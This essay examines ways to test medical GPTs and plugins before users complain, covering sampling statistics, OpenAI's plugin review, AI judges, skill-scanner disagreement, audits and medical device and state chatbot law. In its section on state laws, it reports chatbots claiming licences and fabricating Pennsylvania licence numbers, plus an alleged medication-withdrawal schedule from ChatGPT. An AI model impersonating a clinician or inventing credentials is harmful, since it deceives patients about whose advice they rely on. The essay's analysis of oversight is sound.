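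Cost is a weaker argument against testing medical GPTs than against testing the whole store. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 on automated prompts and assessments for 782 GPTs, or about 1.3 cents each, and estimated that a five-minute human review would cost about $1.25. At those prices, covering all 6,233 medical GPTs that Ogundoyin and colleagues found would cost about $80 by machine or $7,800 by hand. Proper clinical testing would cost more, because it needs more questions and needs doctors to judge the answers. Even at $100 per GPT, testing them all would cost about $620,000, and OpenAI could start with the 899 that have at least 200 conversations for about $90,000.

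## Ways to assess applications without waiting for complaints

A platform can look for faults in an application without exposing users to them by asking it test questions and having experts read the answers. If 2 per cent of a medical GPT's answers are harmful, 150 questions give a 95 per cent chance of at least one harmful answer, because 0.98^150 is about 0.05. If users recognise 10 per cent of harmful answers and report 1 per cent of those, as in the earlier example, it takes about 150,000 conversations to have the same chance of at least one complaint. By then, users will have received about 3,000 harmful answers.

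This comparison assumes that the questions are representative of what users ask. Suppose all the harmful answers are about drug interactions, which come up in 4 per cent of conversations, and the GPT answers half of the interaction questions wrongly. A test without such questions will miss the fault, but a tester who suspects it has a 97 per cent chance of finding it by asking just five. It therefore makes sense to ask about dangerous topics more often than users do, and to correct for that when estimating the overall hazard rate.

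The test also assumes that the experts are reliable. If they miss one harmful answer in five, it needs about 186 questions instead of 150. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the experts wrongly flag 1 per cent of safe answers, an entirely safe GPT has a 78 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in 150 questions. The physicians in Armbruster and colleagues' study seldom agreed on which answers were dangerous, so a platform should get a second opinion before it removes anything.

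A test of this size can detect a fairly common hazard but can't measure it precisely. Three harmful answers out of 150 are compatible with a true rate from 0.4 to 5.7 per cent. A hazard that occurs in one answer in 1,000 would take about 3,000 questions to find with the same confidence.

### Review before listing

A platform can test an application before anyone can use it. OpenAI reviews plugins, its replacement for custom GPTs, before they appear in the public directory. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the builder verifies a personal or business identity, uploads the package and fixes any serious problems that automated checks find. If the plugin connects to an outside server, the builder also gives the review team a video and eight test cases, five showing what the plugin should do and three showing requests it should turn down.

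Eight test questions chosen at random would have only a 15 per cent chance of exposing a hazard that appears in 2 per cent of answers. In this case the builder chooses the questions, runs them in advance and writes the expected results. If the builder wrongly believes that a dose is safe, the plugin can pass by repeating the mistake. The test cases are better suited to showing that a plugin works and stays within its purpose. Plugins that contain only skills don't need test cases, and a custom GPT made of instructions and reference files would probably become a skills-only plugin.

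OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require results to be accurate, but the common reasons for rejection listed in OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* are mostly technical. They include failed connections, failed test cases and undisclosed use of personal data. The guidelines also say that plugins with high user satisfaction may appear more prominently in the directory, so approval can still bring a plugin more users.

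What happens after approval depends on which part of the plugin the builder changes. (A "tool" here is a function on the builder's server that ChatGPT can call.)

| Change to a published plugin | New submission needed? | When users get it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill instructions or plugin description | Yes | After review and publication |
| New tool, or new description of a tool | No | After automated checks |
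| Removal of a tool | No | When a scan detects it |
| Data or results that the server returns | No | Immediately |

The rule for skills is an improvement on the GPT Store, where builders could rewrite a GPT's instructions after people had rated it. The last row shows a serious gap for medicine. If a plugin looks up maximum doses on its builder's server, and the builder accidentally changes 4 grams to 40, users can get the wrong figure immediately. OpenAI scans the servers daily, but the scan compares the tools' definitions with the published ones, and a wrong number in the data would not change the definitions.

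### Checking builders' credentials

OpenAI verifies plugin builders' identities, but its guidelines don't mention clinical qualifications. A platform could ask anyone who claims to be a doctor for a licence number and look it up in the public register. This would take little effort and would catch simple lies.

A genuine licence is still weak evidence that an application is safe, because the model writes the answers. A cardiologist's GPT may give poor advice about children's fevers, and the cardiologist cannot read users' conversations to find out. Requiring a licence would also exclude some useful builders, such as a patient group that knows a rare disease well. Credential checks are more useful for verifying the claims in a listing than for deciding who may build applications.

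### Clinical test sets and automatic judges

Many published results for medical AI come from exam questions. Ruani, in *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, argues that these results measure test-taking ability and don't show whether a chatbot will warn people about dangers. One of Ruani's examples is ChatGPT recommending almond milk for a nut-free diet, a mistake a model could make even if it had passed a nutrition exam.

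Patients' own messages make better test questions, especially vague messages that leave out symptoms. The tester should answer the application's follow-up questions as a patient would. Builders who know the test questions can write the answers into the application's instructions, so the platform needs to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering a similar approach for medical devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a discussion paper in which the agency suggests benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation. One form of confirmation is "shadow deployment", in which a product runs alongside real care without affecting it. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*,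 evaluators would test the product as configured for users, not just the underlying model.

Doctors' time is the main expense, so platforms will want an AI model to read the answers first, as Ogundoyin and colleagues did. The choice of model can make a large difference. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI models as judges of 100 agent skills, 78 of them malicious. The models detected between 35 and 95 per cent of the malicious skills. If judges of medical advice varied as much, finding a 2 per cent hazard would take about 157 questions with the best judge and 430 with the worst. The paper reports no false alarms among the 22 harmless skills, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 13 per cent.

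A platform can test its judge by having doctors read everything the judge flagged and a random sample of the answers it passed. If none of 300 sampled answers is harmful, then by the rule of three, the platform can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of all the answers the judge passed are harmful.

### How far security scanners disagree

ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills, relies on automated checks. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills listed there on 31 May 2026. ClawHub's own automated review, which takes the scanners' results into account, had classed 206 of the skills as malicious.

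| Scanner | What it examines | Flagged, all skills | Flagged, "malicious" skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, with about 70 antivirus and reputation services | 7.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Risky patterns in code and text | 6.6% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and the powers a skill asks for | 48.7% | 6.8% |

At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468, or 0.69 per cent of all the skills scanned. Of the flagged skills, 81.9 per cent had been flagged by just one scanner. This overstates the disagreement, because 91 per cent of those single flags came from SkillSpector, which flags nearly half of all skills. Its flags are advisory and often mean that a skill is powerful, not that it is malicious.

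VirusTotal and static analysis are a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills. They agreed on 586 skills, more than the roughly 340 expected by chance but only 6.5 per cent of all those that either flagged.

No simple rule for combining the scanners works well. Removing every skill that any scanner flagged would remove more than half the marketplace. Removing only those that all three flagged would leave at least 192 of the 206 "malicious" skills in place, because SkillSpector flagged just 14 of them. Koc and colleagues recommend layered checks, with people judging the disputed cases. Readers cannot tell from their data which scanner is right, because an AI model produced nearly all of ClawHub's verdicts and the dataset includes no human labels. Several of the researchers work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector.

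All three scanners look for security problems. A skill with a harmless-looking but wrong table of children's doses could pass every one of them.

### Random audits and repeat tests

Checks prompted by complaints or popularity will rarely cover the 5,660 medical GPTs without a rating. A random audit gives each of them the same chance of selection. If a platform tested 100 and found 20 unsafe, it could estimate that between 13 and 29 per cent of all unrated medical GPTs were unsafe. Even a large number of ratings can't support that estimate, because the rated GPTs are not a random sample.

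An audit like this provides little information about any particular GPT outside the sample. It also gives a GPT with ten conversations the same weight as one with ten thousand, so a platform that wants to know how often patients get harmful advice should sample conversations instead. OpenAI could do this more easily than outside researchers because it runs the service, but it would need users' permission or a way to remove personal details before doctors read the messages.

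Test results also go out of date. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists changes that can alter a product's behaviour, including a new underlying model, new prompts and a different way of retrieving documents. A builder may not know the model has changed. The FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect such changes, and whether they should repeat benchmarks and have clinicians review samples periodically.

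Repeating the same 150 questions would reveal a drastic change but may well miss a smaller one. If a new model doubled the hazard rate from 2 to 4 per cent, the expected number of harmful answers would rise only from three to six, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Detecting it reliably would take about 1,100 questions on each model. It would be cheaper for OpenAI to run one large test of each new model and for builders to test only what their own instructions and files add.

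### Making user feedback more useful

Platforms that actively assess applications still need complaints, and they could learn much more from them by using a structured harm report. The report would record what the application advised, whether the user followed the advice, what happened next and who said the advice was wrong. It would also include the conversation if the user agreed. In the case of the man who took ibuprofen with warfarin, a reviewer would see which drugs he took, the application's answer and the pharmacist's correction. The report should go to the platform as well as the builder.

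Platforms could also ask a random sample of users what happened. In the earlier example of a GPT with 10,000 conversations a month, users recognise 20 harmful answers a month and report an average of 0.2. If the platform asked after one conversation in ten and 30 per cent of users replied, it would learn of an average of 0.6, three times as many. Asking a week later could also help, because some users will have spoken to a pharmacist or doctor by then. But even if the delay doubled the share of errors that users recognised, the platform would learn of only about one harmful answer a month, so surveys cannot replace expert checks.

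Publishing the number of users, reports and confirmed faults would help people judge how much a lack of complaints means. Confirmed faults deserve more prominence than raw report counts, which a competitor could inflate with false reports.

A medical application could carry the label "Not assessed" where its page now shows an empty space instead of stars. The label would be less misleading than a blank, which some people may take to mean that the application is merely new. It should refer to expert assessment and stay in place however many stars users give. The page for an assessed application could show the date of the assessment, the number of questions asked, the harmful answers found and the model tested. Without these details, people may take "Assessed" to mean "safe", even after the model has changed.

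### Medical device law

Some legal duties apply whether or not anyone has complained. Under US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. Cooley's *AI Chatbots' Medical Claims Draw Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026) explains that the FDA judges intention from evidence such as a product's design, advertising and what it communicates. A disclaimer alone therefore doesn't determine whether a product is a device. A GPT that asks about symptoms and suggests a diagnosis is much more likely to count as one than a GPT that offers tips on managing stress.

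There are exceptions for general wellness software and for some tools that help professionals make decisions. The second exception depends partly on whether the professional can check the reasons for a recommendation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support dealt only with tools for professionals, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes.

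Cooley says action against chatbots has come mainly from state attorneys general, not the FDA. Developers can still seek FDA clearance. McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 a company called UpDoc announced clearance for what it describes as the first medical device software to use patient-facing language models.

In a non-binding discussion paper published in August 2026, the FDA raises the possibility that tools for patients are riskier than tools for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter point out that the paper leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

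In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosis or treatment. An independent body generally has to assess software that informs such decisions before it is sold, and the manufacturer must then collect safety data and report serious incidents. But intended purpose depends largely on how the manufacturer describes the software in its materials, so a GPT whose builder describes it as educational may fall outside the rules even if patients use it for diagnosis.

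### State laws on chatbots that pose as clinicians

US states have concentrated on false claims to be a doctor or nurse, which are easier to prove than bad advice. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) bans AI systems from using terms that falsely suggest a licensed person is providing care or advice. It applies to anyone who "develops or deploys" such a system, which could include both a GPT's builder and OpenAI. Each use of a banned term is a separate violation, and licensing boards can seek an injunction. The law took effect at the start of 2026 (Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta, 2026).

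California's boards do not appear to have brought a case under it yet. Enforcement may still start with a complaint, since the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) advises people to check that a provider has a licence and to report any AI system that impersonates one. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) reports that a second California law on AI in health care, AB 1979, passed on 30 September 2026. The version amended in July would have applied medical privacy rules to businesses that offer health chatbots, but it set no accuracy standard for the chatbots' advice.

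The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator looked for violations on Character.AI, a site where users build chatbot characters for other people to talk to. The investigator searched for "psychiatry" and chose Emilie, a "Doctor of psychiatry" with about 45,500 user interactions. When the investigator described feeling sad and tired, Emilie mentioned depression and offered an assessment. When asked about a licence, Emilie claimed to have one in Pennsylvania and made up a licence number.

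Pennsylvania sued Character.AI on 1 May 2026 under a law that does not require it to show that anyone was injured. Character.AI argues that the characters are fictional and that the site tells users so. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* that characters on five other sites also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a reporter prompted them, although the reporter had to create some of the doctor characters.

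Other states have gone further. Delaware bars AI systems from using titles such as "doctor" and "registered nurse", and *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Some of these laws may not last, because a December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

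Private lawsuits usually come only after someone has been hurt. In one case, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. A ban on posing as a doctor would not necessarily prevent such a case, because a chatbot can give the same schedule without claiming any qualification.

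### Cost, delay and small builders

If a doctor takes five minutes to judge each answer and charges $150 an hour, a 150-question test costs about $1,900. That is far more than the $100 per GPT assumed earlier, and testing all 6,233 medical GPTs would cost about $11.7 million. An automatic judge that sent only a tenth of the answers to doctors would reduce the total to about $1.2 million, plus the cost of checking the judge. Each major change of model could mean paying much of that cost again.

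Few people who make a free GPT in an evening would pay $1,900 to list it. If builders had to pay, the store would lose many careless applications but also some good ones, such as a nurse's guide to preparing for a colonoscopy. Most of the remaining applications would come from companies. It would be fairer for the platform to pay, since it controls the model and can spread the cost over all its users.

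The platform could also match the test to the risk. It could screen every medical application automatically and fully test those that advise on doses or emergencies before listing them. It could test the others once they reached 1,000 conversations. Until then, they would carry the "Not assessed" label and remain subject to random audits. Only 358 of the medical GPTs had that many conversations, so testing them would cost about $670,000. A GPT with a 2 per cent hazard rate would give about 20 harmful answers before its test, compared with an average of 1,000 before its first complaint.

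Review can also delay corrections. A builder who finds a wrong dose in a published skill must submit a new version for review. OpenAI does not estimate how long this will take or accept requests to speed it up. Until the new version is approved, the builder can either leave the dangerous one online or withdraw the whole plugin. For medical applications, OpenAI could let builders switch off a single faulty skill immediately and review safety corrections first.
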